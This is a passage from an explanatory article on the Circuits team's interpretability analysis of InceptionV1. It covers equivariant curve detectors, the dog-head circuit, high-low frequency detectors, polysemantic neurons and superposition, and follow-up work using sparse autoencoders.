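This is the grid for an arc that bulges to the right. A neuron that uses it must also take its inputs from early detectors for arcs that bulge right and left, instead of from $A$ and $B$. With both the grid and the inputs rotated, the new neuron gives the rotated picture a score of 7, the same as the old neuron gave the original.

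Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance, a term from the mathematics of symmetry. A function $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set. Here $x$ is an image, $g$ a rotation, and $f(x)$ the list of responses from the ten curve detectors. On the left-hand side, one rotates the image and then computes the responses. On the right-hand side, one computes the responses first and then moves each one along to the neuron for the rotated orientation. For the weights, the same symmetry means that

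$$W_{g(p),\,g(i),\,g(j)} = W_{p,\,i,\,j}$$

where $p$ is a position in the grid, and $g(i)$ and $g(j)$ are the rotated versions of the two neurons. The weight then depends only on how the two neurons are oriented relative to each other and to the line between them. This saves a great deal of work. If a family of ten neurons feeds another family of ten, there are 100 grids to understand, but with exact symmetry ten would be enough, one for each relative angle.

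InceptionV1 has this symmetry only approximately. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but a square grid fits exactly onto itself only after quarter turns. Some families also lack a member, and a neuron may have slightly different connections from the others in its family or some small exception. Olah and colleagues warned that treating such a neuron as just another copy could leave gaps in the explanation.

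They found the same pattern with other transformations. Many neurons in the middle layers come in mirrored pairs, and neurons that detect colour often come in several hues. Some circuits use a symmetric family to build a neuron that ignores the transformation. A circle looks the same however it is rotated, so a circle detector takes input from curve detectors of every orientation, each in its own part of the window. Detectors for small curves feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and detectors for large curves feed a large one in mixed4a. Other circuits ignore one transformation but not another. Line detectors, for example, are excited by neurons that detect a change of colour across the line, whichever colours are involved, and inhibited by those that detect a change of colour along it.

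Olah and colleagues also used equivariance to test their catalogue of features. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. They didn't tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. But its version of mixed3b contained detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur, and "divots" (sharp curves that stick out), all of which they had already found in InceptionV1. They considered this a successful and fairly non-trivial prediction. Because the design guaranteed rotated copies of whatever the model learned, only the presence of these features counts as evidence.

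### A network with hand-written weights

The team's most demanding test was to write the weights themselves. In 2020, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of a five-layer network with hundreds of neurons, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata expanded this network for *Curve Circuits*. The team called it a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code.

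The original circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters, according to *200 COP in MI*, Neel Nanda's list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Equivariance makes it feasible to write so many by hand, because one can define a grid once and have the program rotate it for the rest of the family.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explainable AI, concludes from the close match between the hand-written and natural detectors on drawn curves that the team had split up this part of InceptionV1 correctly and had captured how the circuit is organised. The match alone doesn't establish this. The evidence about organisation comes from the original weights, which the team had studied before writing its own. The hand-written weights add a check for completeness, because a network that lacks a necessary step will probably not detect curves, while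 a verbal account that lacks one can still sound finished.

The hand-written network mostly leaves out colour and texture, so it is less robust than InceptionV1. This is a large omission, because finding curves in drawings on a plain background is the easy part of the task.

A further test is to replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the hand-written ones and see whether the model still works. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda writes that the team did this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Nanda lists as open questions how much performance can be recovered and whether colour can be hand-coded too. "Mostly" is hard to interpret without knowing how well InceptionV1 performs with the curve detectors switched off. They are ten of the 480 neurons in mixed3b, and if the model classified nearly as well without them, even poor replacements would appear to recover most of its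 performance.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Curve detectors are close to the pixels, where one might expect weights to be easiest to interpret. Olah and colleagues therefore also described a dog-head circuit that spans four layers much deeper in the network. ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for telling them apart.

Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads that face left and one for dog heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. The network then combines them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

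The grids of weights show where each part has to be. One neuron in the right-facing pathway detects a head together with a neck. The right-facing head detector excites it only from the side of the window where the head should be, and the arrangement is flipped in the left-facing pathway. In the final step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can meet at the same point.

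In the real network, mutual inhibition makes the circuit behave only partly like the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. If the inhibition were as strong as the excitation, the final neuron would compute $|L-R|$, the same formula as for the boundary detector, with $L$ and $R$ now standing for the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. It would give 1 for a head that faces one way and 0 if there were no evidence, or equal evidence for both directions. The expanded weights across these steps would cancel here too, so a researcher who multiplied the weights straight through would miss the circuit.

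Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training could produce this. The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, roughly as people who thought image classifiers mainly detect texture would have expected. Parts of heads also influence the later detectors by more direct routes than the two pathways.

Olah and colleagues planned a separate article on this circuit, in which they would test their explanation by editing the weights, but the thread ended without it. That leaves the removal of the right-facing head-and-neck neuron, which Olah covered in a single line of the 2020 talk. To judge the resulting errors on right-facing animals, a reader would want to know how many left-facing animals the edited network also got wrong, and what happened when the team removed another neuron from the same layer. If the removal caused errors only on right-facing animals,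 it is good evidence that the network handles the two directions separately and needs this neuron despite having more direct routes.

Removing a neuron shows that the network needs it, but not how the neuron works, because many explanations would predict the same damage. Flipping the neuron's grid of weights from left to right would be a more telling test. If the team's explanation is correct, the neuron should then respond to right-facing heads on the wrong side of the neck, which few rival explanations would predict.

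### The long tail of small weights

Most of the weights played no part in these explanations. Of the 6,400 expanded weights that connect mixed3a to a single curve detector, ten early curve detectors would account for only 250. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights, because there are too many small ones to examine. In *Visualizing Weights*, they say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights, and that this part could be "very important and subtle".

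The hand-written network has no unexplained tail, because every weight was chosen for a reason, yet it responds to drawn curves much as InceptionV1 does. InceptionV1's unexplained tail therefore can't be essential for detecting drawn curves. It may matter more in photographs, where the hand-written network is weakest.

Many small weights can also add up to one strong connection. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, with a coefficient of 0.1 for each. If the feature excites a later neuron with strength 1, the connection appears in the network as 100 weights of 0.1. Ranking the weights by size puts each of them below a single neuron's weight of 0.2, although the feature as a whole has five times as much influence as that neuron.

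The extra curve detectors that Gorton found in InceptionV1 are combinations of neurons, so a diagram of connections between individual neurons can't show them properly. The problem gets worse in deeper layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that polysemantic neurons limited the original circuit analysis there, and it traces circuits between learned combinations of neurons instead. By 2023, Olah thought that researchers couldn't really know what the weights were doing until they understood how features overlap, and that unknown behaviour could suddenly appear.

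Because there are so many weights, Voss and colleagues suggested summarising them with a few components. A handful often accounts for much of the variation, sometimes for a whole family of neurons. But a component can combine unrelated things, and it doesn't correspond to a neuron with its own ReLU, which makes the analysis much messier.

One could also test directly whether the small weights matter. Nanda proposed applying causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to the curve circuit. The method replaces every activation that an explanation treats as irrelevant with a value from another input, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. For the curve detectors, this would replace the signals that arrive through the small weights and keep those from lines and early curves unchanged. Nanda expected that adapting the method to images would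 take considerable thought, because precisely controlled images are much harder to create than precisely controlled text.

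## What are high-low frequency detectors, and why did finding them matter?

High-low frequency detectors are a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a. Each one fires when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to curves in animals, but the Circuits team had no reason to expect neurons like these. Olah and colleagues found them confusing at first, but later thought them simple and elegant. The team also used the detectors to answer the worry that people who study a network through pictures and weights might only recognise features they could have guessed.

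### Fine detail beside blur

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. In a photograph of a hummingbird against an out-of-focus garden, the feathers have a high spatial frequency because their brightness rises and falls every few pixels, while the garden has a low one because its brightness takes dozens of pixels to change. For stripes whose brightness follows $\cos(2\pi f x)$, where $x$ is position in pixels, the frequency is $f$ and the stripes repeat every $1/f$ pixels. Stripes 4 pixels apart have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and stripes 40 pixels apart have a frequency of 0.025.

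A simple edge detector can miss where the feathers end. It subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, so if the bird and the garden are equally bright on average, the result is close to zero. The frequency still changes there, and that change often marks the outline of the main object, because photographers tend to focus on what they want to show.

The fifteen neurons detect changes in frequency, which don't always coincide with object boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* includes examples where the frequency changes although no object ends, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. An object can also end without a change in frequency, as when a smooth cup stands in front of a smooth wall, and then these neurons have little to respond to. InceptionV1's boundary detectors are in the next layer and combine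 several cues.

### Pictures, photographs and drawn patterns

The team's feature visualizations show a busy texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, with the boundary at a different angle from neuron to neuron. For neuron 3a:136, the team also penalized similar images, and every result kept the contrast in frequency. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the team thought these probably lay outside the area that affects the neuron.

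Next, the team collected the ImageNet crops that activated 3a:136 most strongly. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the small feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick.

For the third test, the team drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees. Unlike a plain line, these patterns look different after half a turn, because the fine detail moves to the opposite side.

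This evidence is more limited than the evidence for curve detectors. The photographs, like the synthesised images, show only what activates the neuron most. The team reported no sample of weaker activations, as there was for 3b:379, so a weak second function could have gone unnoticed. The case for high-low frequency detectors therefore depends more on their weights.

### Where the orientation comes from

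The team considered two ways the network could build these neurons. The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain cruder detectors of the same contrast, which mixed3a would then refine, much as it refines early curves. Or conv2d2 might only detect fine and coarse textures in general, and a mixed3a neuron's orientation would come from where in its window each kind of texture excites it. The first option was a serious possibility, since *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mentions a handful of conv2d2 neurons that respond to different textures on different sides.

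The weights support the second option. Most of the conv2d2 neurons connected to 3a:110 fall into two groups. One group excites it from the left of the window and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The team found the same two groups, arranged at different angles, connected to each of the other high-low frequency detectors. One group appeared to detect fine textures and the other coarse ones.

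To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers with a few components. Let $W_{p,i,j}$ be the expanded weight from conv2d2 neuron $i$, at position $p$ in the window, to detector $j$. The factorisation is

$$W_{p,i,j} \approx S^{\text{high}}_{p,j}\,H_i + S^{\text{low}}_{p,j}\,L_i, \qquad H_i \ge 0,\quad L_i \ge 0$$

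The lists $H$ and $L$ show how much each conv2d2 neuron contributes to the high-frequency factor and the low-frequency factor. The grids $S$ show where in the window each factor excites or inhibits the detector. The team called the method "one-sided" because it allowed negative numbers in the grids but not in the lists.

The published coefficients for the five neurons that contribute most to each factor are

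$$\text{HF} = 0.93\,u_1 + 0.73\,u_2 + 0.66\,u_3 + 0.59\,u_4 + 0.55\,u_5 + \dots$$

$$\text{LF} = 0.44\,v_1 + 0.41\,v_2 + 0.38\,v_3 + 0.36\,v_4 + 0.34\,v_5 + \dots$$

where the $u$ and $v$ are the activations of those neurons. The team also factorised the connections from one layer further back, conv2d1. There the coefficients were 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53 and 0.52 for high frequency, and 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.42 for low frequency.

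The 0.93 and the 0.44 are not directly comparable. Doubling every number in $H$ and halving the matching grid leaves the product unchanged, so the overall size of a list means little. Comparisons within a list are safer. In conv2d2, the fifth coefficient is 59% of the first for high frequency and 77% for low frequency, so the low-frequency signal is spread more evenly among these leading neurons.

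With the two factors in place of individual neurons, the value of a detector before its ReLU becomes

$$z_j \approx b_j + \sum_p \Big(S^{\text{high}}_{p,j}\,\text{HF}(p) + S^{\text{low}}_{p,j}\,\text{LF}(p)\Big)$$

A detector with a 3×3 window over the 192 channels of conv2d2 has 1,728 expanded weights. The factorisation replaces these with 18 numbers, nine for each grid, plus two lists that the whole family shares.

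### An edge filter for texture

The two grids are nearly mirror images in sign. Where the high-frequency factor excites a detector, the low-frequency factor inhibits it, and vice versa. The team also noticed that the columns of weights follow a 1-2-1 pattern, like the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in images. The Sobel filter's own numbers make a convenient example:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&-1\\ 2&0&-2\\ 1&0&-1 \end{pmatrix}$$

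If the high-frequency grid is $K$, the low-frequency grid is $-K$ and the bias is zero, the detector adds up $K \times (\text{HF}-\text{LF})$ over the nine positions. When $\text{HF}-\text{LF}$ is 1 in fine texture and −1 in blur, the detector gives the following results.

| Window | Left column | Right column | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture left, blur right | 4 × 1 | −4 × −1 | 8 | 8 |
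| Blur left, texture right | 4 × −1 | −4 × 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Texture everywhere | 4 × 1 | −4 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur everywhere | 4 × −1 | −4 × −1 | 0 | 0 |

The detector works like an edge filter, except that it compares texture instead of brightness. Rotating $K$ gives a detector for another orientation, using the same two lists of neurons. This is simpler than the curve circuit, where the inputs have to rotate as well. Olah and colleagues found a close parallel in colour vision, where InceptionV1 combines a general colour factor with a black-and-white factor to build neurons that detect colour on one side and its absence on the other.

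The evidence that all the detectors use the same inputs comes from the step before the factorisation, when the team inspected the detectors' weights and kept finding the same two groups. The factorisation can't prove this by itself, because fitting one pair of lists to the whole family assumes it. The team also tested whether the factors respond to frequency in general or only to particular textures. It drew patterns with a single frequency, rotated them, and varied the wavelength from the full width of the image to a tenth of it. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and orientation made little difference.

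The team reported some complications:

- The team said that leaving out the nonlinear steps was not a great approximation of the model's behaviour, though it gives a reasonable idea of how one neuron would influence another.
- The bottleneck before the 3×3 convolution already gives the expanded weights a structure much like that of the factorisation, which may be why the two factors came out so clearly. But the team found similar factors in other networks that have no such bottleneck.
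- The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas. This might explain why the feature visualizations show only those colours on the high-frequency side.
- Neuron conv2d2:181 already detects a contrast between textures, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

The last of these, conv2d2:181, let the team test the rival explanation. If mixed3a used the orientation that this neuron already has, the neuron's weights to detector 3a:70 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the two textures meet. Instead, the neuron contributes much like the other high-frequency neurons, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The team suggested that it may just respond more strongly to fine patterns. The result counts against the rival explanation, though it comes from only one connection.

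### How the next layer uses the detectors

To see where the signal from high-low frequency detectors goes, the team ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their connections to the whole family, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. Others detect bumps, lines, curves or textures, and one, 3b:365, detects an hourglass shape.

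The boundary detectors respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine detail. Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. High-low frequency detectors excite it along a vertical line, whether they respond to fine detail on the left or the right. This makes sense, since an object can be on either side of its outline. The neuron also responds to edges, changes of colour and the ends of lines. *An Overview of Early Vision* describes high-low frequency detectors as perhaps the most important cue for boundaries, and boundary detection as the "goal" for which training created them.

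The inhibitory weights carry information too. A change of frequency excites the double boundary detector 3b:314 where a boundary should be and inhibits it where the object should continue without a break.

The team called boundary detection by far the main use of the family. Eight out of twenty is suggestive, but judging it requires knowing how common boundary detectors are among all 480 neurons of mixed3b. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. A more direct test would be to switch off the fifteen neurons and measure how the boundary detectors respond to photographs.

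*An Overview of Early Vision* also lists four larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a. There is some evidence that the signal matters less towards the end of a network. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) used probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a layer's activations. Probes for high-low frequency were most accurate in intermediate layers and less accurate in the earliest and latest ones, while probes for snakes kept improving with depth. One would expect this if the network uses changes of frequency as a step towards recognising objects and no longer needs to represent them in its final layer.

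### Had anyone predicted them?

Olah and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors as a feature they "didn't anticipate in advance". They hoped interpretability could teach people new ways of thinking about the world, and suggested these neurons might be a small success of that kind.

Some neuroscientists found the neurons less surprising. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, described very similar units more than two months before "Zoom In" appeared. They started from a report that some cells in area V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual system, prefer blurred shapes. They looked for the same preference in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found what they called "blur-contrast boundary" units. They connected these units to research on boundaries where texture changes but brightness does not, including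 1998 studies of the cat's visual cortex. They also predicted that such cells could exist in the visual cortex. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since described a parallel in mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

High-low frequency detectors were new to the Circuits team, but vision scientists already had a concept that fitted them. This weakens the idea that the network taught people something new, but strengthens the case that the features are real, because two groups with different starting points and methods arrived at much the same description.

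Entezari and Bair's work also supports the Circuits team's approach, because open-ended inspection found many units that a test designed around a specific hypothesis had missed. They first showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and looked for units that clearly preferred an intermediate level. In the second convolutional layer, seven of the 256 units passed this strict test, and only one of those detected a boundary between sharp and blurred areas. The test works badly for boundary detectors because blurring the whole image increases the unit's response to one side of its window and reduces its response to the other. Entezari and Bair then inspected the image patches that most excited or suppressed each unit. They judged subjectively that 36 units mainly detected these boundaries and another 16 did so as a secondary function.

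A fixed vocabulary can cause similar trouble. Network Dissection, an earlier method, labels each neuron with the concept it matches best from a prepared list. In *An Overview of Early Vision*, Olah and colleagues report that Network Dissection found only weak matches for many neurons in mixed3b, often to objects that such an early layer probably can't detect. Its best match for neuron 3b:372 was a cat, but the neuron appears to detect whiskers that point left. A researcher who looks at the images can describe features that aren't on the list.

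### Three other surprises

High-low frequency detectors are a favourable example because the team found a short explanation that fits both the images and the weights. Other surprises in the thread did not lead to such an explanation.

Mixed3a contains neurons that look like triangle detectors, which the network builds from lines. The next layer often seems to use them just to detect several edges at once, or together with many other neurons to find convex boundaries. People easily accept a triangle detector as a feature because they have a word for it, so examining the weights here corrected an intuitive label rather than just confirming what people expected to see. That correction required someone to check how the next layer uses the neurons, and the team looked at many neurons for only a few minutes each.

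The team unexpectedly found that curve detectors prefer short perpendicular lines, a pattern called combing, but couldn't settle on an explanation. *Curve Detectors* raises the possibility that combing is the kind of feature Ilyas and colleagues had described, one that helps a network classify images but makes little sense to people. Combing shows that the method can pick up a pattern nobody was looking for, but the argument from high-low frequency detectors also depends on understanding the pattern.

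Schubert found the horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer by accident and took them for a bug. The team suspected that the stripes help the network keep track of vertical position, which it would otherwise lose when it averages each channel over the whole image. Petrov and colleagues report that training a simplified network on images rotated by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, and that removing the averaging step made them disappear. The team then repeated both changes in three standard networks and got the same results, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without the averaging step.

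The stripes are a pattern across a whole layer, not a feature, but the team tested what caused them by changing the conditions it thought responsible and retraining the network. It didn't run such a test for high-low frequency detectors. One way to do so would be to train a network on photographs that are in focus throughout. If blurred backgrounds are the main reason for the detectors, the detectors should become rarer or weaker. If they persist, other differences in texture are probably enough to produce them.

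### What the method could fail to recognise

High-low frequency detectors are unintuitive only in that people may not think of them in advance. They are easy to understand once somebody points them out, because "fine on one side, coarse on the other" describes them briefly in familiar terms, and photographers already knew about blurred backgrounds. Other features might be unintuitive in a different way, because people can't describe them even after long study. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* makes a suitably modest claim, that it is possible to understand "at least somewhat unintuitive features".

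The thread's definition of a meaningful feature excludes features that nobody can describe, which makes them hard to find. Researchers may classify a neuron that computes something useful of this kind as polysemantic or not yet understood. Many neurons in mixed3b have no simple description. Some seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. From the pictures alone, researchers can't tell whether these neurons are unfinished versions of later features, mixtures of several features, or complete features for which people have no concept.

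To show that the method had missed a feature, a researcher would need evidence that the feature is real that doesn't depend on describing it. For example, a neuron with the same unexplained response might appear every time the network is retrained, and removing it might cause consistent errors. If people who had studied the neuron still couldn't predict its response to new photographs, the network would be using something they had failed to understand.

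Equivariance offers another way to search for features. A program could look for families of neurons whose weights are rotated copies of one pattern, before anyone knows what the neurons detect. The Circuits team mostly found its families by going through the neurons and grouping those that seemed similar, which favours features that people can recognise by eye.

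## How much of InceptionV1 was explained, and is the neuron the right unit?

In the June 2020 talk, Olah said that InceptionV1 had roughly 10,000 neurons, of which the team understood about 3,000 "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a make up only 25 of those 3,000. The claim to understand nearly all the others rests on far less work.

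The team used "early vision" to mean the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons. If the 80% refers to these neurons, about 845 of them had a good explanation. With an overall figure of 30%, that leaves about 2,155 explained neurons among the roughly 8,900 in the later layers, or 24%.

### A catalogue of the first five layers

The thread's catalogue of these neurons grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1.

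| Layer | Neurons | Typical groups |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of which side is darker, colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, high-low frequency contrasts, black and white, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, eyes, crude small heads |

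Filters in deeper layers are harder to sort into categories. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the catalogue, two simple categories cover 85% of the filters in conv2d0, while mixed3b needs more than a dozen complex categories.

The team judged these neurons by the same kinds of evidence as the curve detectors, though often in much less depth. Sometimes a quick look is enough, as with the black-and-white detector in mixed3a. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so it fires when none of those colours is present.

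Olah gave no criterion for understanding a neuron "quite well", and the people who proposed the explanations also decided whether they were good enough. The team suspected that some of its neuron groups were "real", but acknowledged that many others were categories of convenience or ones in which it had low confidence. It would have helped to have other people sort the same neurons and to publish how often the two sortings agreed.

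Counting whole neurons also hides how much of each neuron's behaviour an explanation covers. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output, yet it counts as one understood neuron, just as a perfectly explained neuron would. Olah did not present 3,000 neurons as close to the whole network. In the same talk, he said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try, and asked how one would even formalise "fully understand".

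### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to several different things, so no single explanation fits them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualizations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle visual property they share.

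Olah and colleagues distinguished polysemantic neurons like this one from neurons that respond to several versions of one thing, such as the dog-head neuron that fires whichever way the head faces.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret individually, and the weights between them are even harder. If an earlier neuron responds to wheels and whiskers, and a later one responds to cars and cats, a single positive weight between them sensibly connects wheels to cars and whiskers to cats, but it also connects wheels to cats and whiskers to cars. If each neuron has five meanings, one weight represents 25 such connections, and researchers can't examine them separately. They have to guess which connections the network needs and which are side effects that other weights cancel.

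Olah and colleagues considered polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their whole approach. They hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

### Cars stored in dog neurons

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggests that training can produce such neurons even when the network is able to detect their features separately. The car detector in mixed4c appears to respond only to cars. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer, instead of building the expected car detector from it, spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This is evidence against the explanation that detecting cars and detecting dogs involve too much of the same computation for the network to keep them apart.

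"Zoom In" called this spreading of a car feature across dog neurons superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons because the network doesn't need one just for cars. Cars and dogs excite different combinations of the dog neurons, so a later layer can still tell which is present, as long as the two don't appear together.

The circuit shows that mixing can happen after the network has already separated two things. But it is only one circuit, and the explanation that mixing saves neurons was a conjecture. One could test it by training the network with wider layers and checking whether the car signal gets its own neuron.

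### Three features in two neurons

A small calculation shows how superposition works and when it fails. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs to store three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad d_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

If the features are present with strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the two neurons' activations are $a = f_1d_1+f_2d_2+f_3d_3$. The next layer recovers feature $i$ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_i\cdot a)$. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. The −0.5 is interference, a false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another.

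| Features present | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1, and feature 2 at strength 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is perfect. With two present at full strength, both readings drop by half. A weak feature next to a strong one disappears, and if all three are present at full strength, nothing is left. (The example lets neurons take negative values, which InceptionV1's neurons can't do after their ReLU, so a real layer would need a somewhat different arrangement.)

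Larger layers have much more room. The layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, so its space has 480 dimensions and at most 480 mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The dot product of two random directions in 480 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{480}$, or 0.05, which is a tenth of the interference in the example. Interference from several features adds up, and with ten others present at full strength it is typically about $\sqrt{10/480}$, or 0.14.

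Superposition depends on features being rare, as they often are in images. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026).

If features are in superposition, some of them may not stand out in any single neuron. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a teaching page, points out that feature directions would all be at right angles if each neuron were an independent feature, but in practice they aren't. In the 2020 talk, Olah had worried that there might be "hidden features" that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. The catalogue covered the layers neuron by neuron, so it could not reveal such features.

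### Back to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders

In 2024, Gorton returned to the first five layers with a method that researchers had developed mainly for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of another network. It rewrites each list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

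Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make two things small at once:

$$\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises active features. The autoencoder learns the features from data, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes it to reconstruct each input with fewer features or weaker activations.

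Gorton trained each autoencoder on five billion activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions produce only small activations, often because they show background, so Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. The expansion factor, which sets the dictionary's size, rose from 2 in conv2d0 to 8 in mixed3a and mixed3b. Within those last two layers, Gorton trained only on the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where the curve detectors are. To see what a feature responds to, Gorton sampled photographs from ten equal intervals of its activation.

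The dictionaries contained features that the catalogue had missed. One in conv2d1 detects a gradual change in brightness. The Circuits team had been unable to categorise the neuron that contributes most to it, conv2d1:44. In the autoencoder's decomposition, this neuron contributes to several features, including brightness gradients in different orientations, colour contrasts, and edges. The autoencoder could also split neurons that had seemed to make sense. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both with the same orientation.

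Curve detectors were a natural test because much was already known about them. Gorton drew artificial curves, as the Circuits team had done, and measured how the new features responded. Some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons, where no single neuron responded. This is good evidence because the gaps were documented years before anyone had a method for filling them.

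Gorton also examined one of the "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations. The autoencoder split it into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was still a double curve detector. Gorton suspected this third feature was an error in the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$. As the penalty grew, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger.

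That fits the idea that the neuron holds two features in superposition, but it doesn't prove it. A stronger penalty favours whichever description needs less total activation, which may not be the one the rest of the network uses. It would be more convincing to show that changing only the left-curve feature affects neurons in mixed4a differently from changing only the right-curve feature.

Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented these results as examples. Gorton felt they were representative of a wider trend but didn't test this systematically in the paper, so it has no new coverage figure to compare with the 80%. We know that some of the unexplained neurons contribute to understandable features, but not how many.

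A feature may also be spread across more than one layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports examples of superposition across layers, where a single layer's dictionary would show only part of the feature.

### Finding the families automatically

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) checked whether the catalogue's families are real groups by automatically searching mixed3b for rotated copies of features, using activations instead of weights.

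A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with a harder task. It receives the activations for one image and has to predict the activations for that image in 32 versions, made up of 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each feature's entry in the dictionary therefore has 32 blocks, one for every version of the image. Rotating a feature amounts to shuffling its blocks, so one can measure how similar two features are when the better match is allowed to rotate or flip:

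$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\; \cos\big(d_i,\; g(d_j)\big)$$

Two curve detectors with different orientations score close to 1, even though their activations might have little in common when compared directly. When Gorton mapped the features by this measure, they fell into clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits team had proposed by eye. A standard sparse autoencoder gave much less distinct clusters. The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. As expected, the pattern for a curve feature repeats only after a full turn, while the pattern for a line feature repeats after half a turn.

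This supports the families that involve rotation. It provides little evidence about groups such as colour detectors or textures, because the method searched only for the symmetries Gorton built into it. Some clusters also had internal structure that a list of families leaves out. For example, the cluster for divots and corners ranged gradually from angular to curved.

### One curve feature or many?

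If orientation varies continuously, even a complete list of curve detectors may be the wrong description. Gorton presented evidence in 2024 that the curve features form a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in the layer's activation space. Fel and colleagues later examined this manifold in much more detail, but they called it "previously undiscovered".

They changed the dictionary so that each entry is a block of several directions instead of one. The reconstruction becomes

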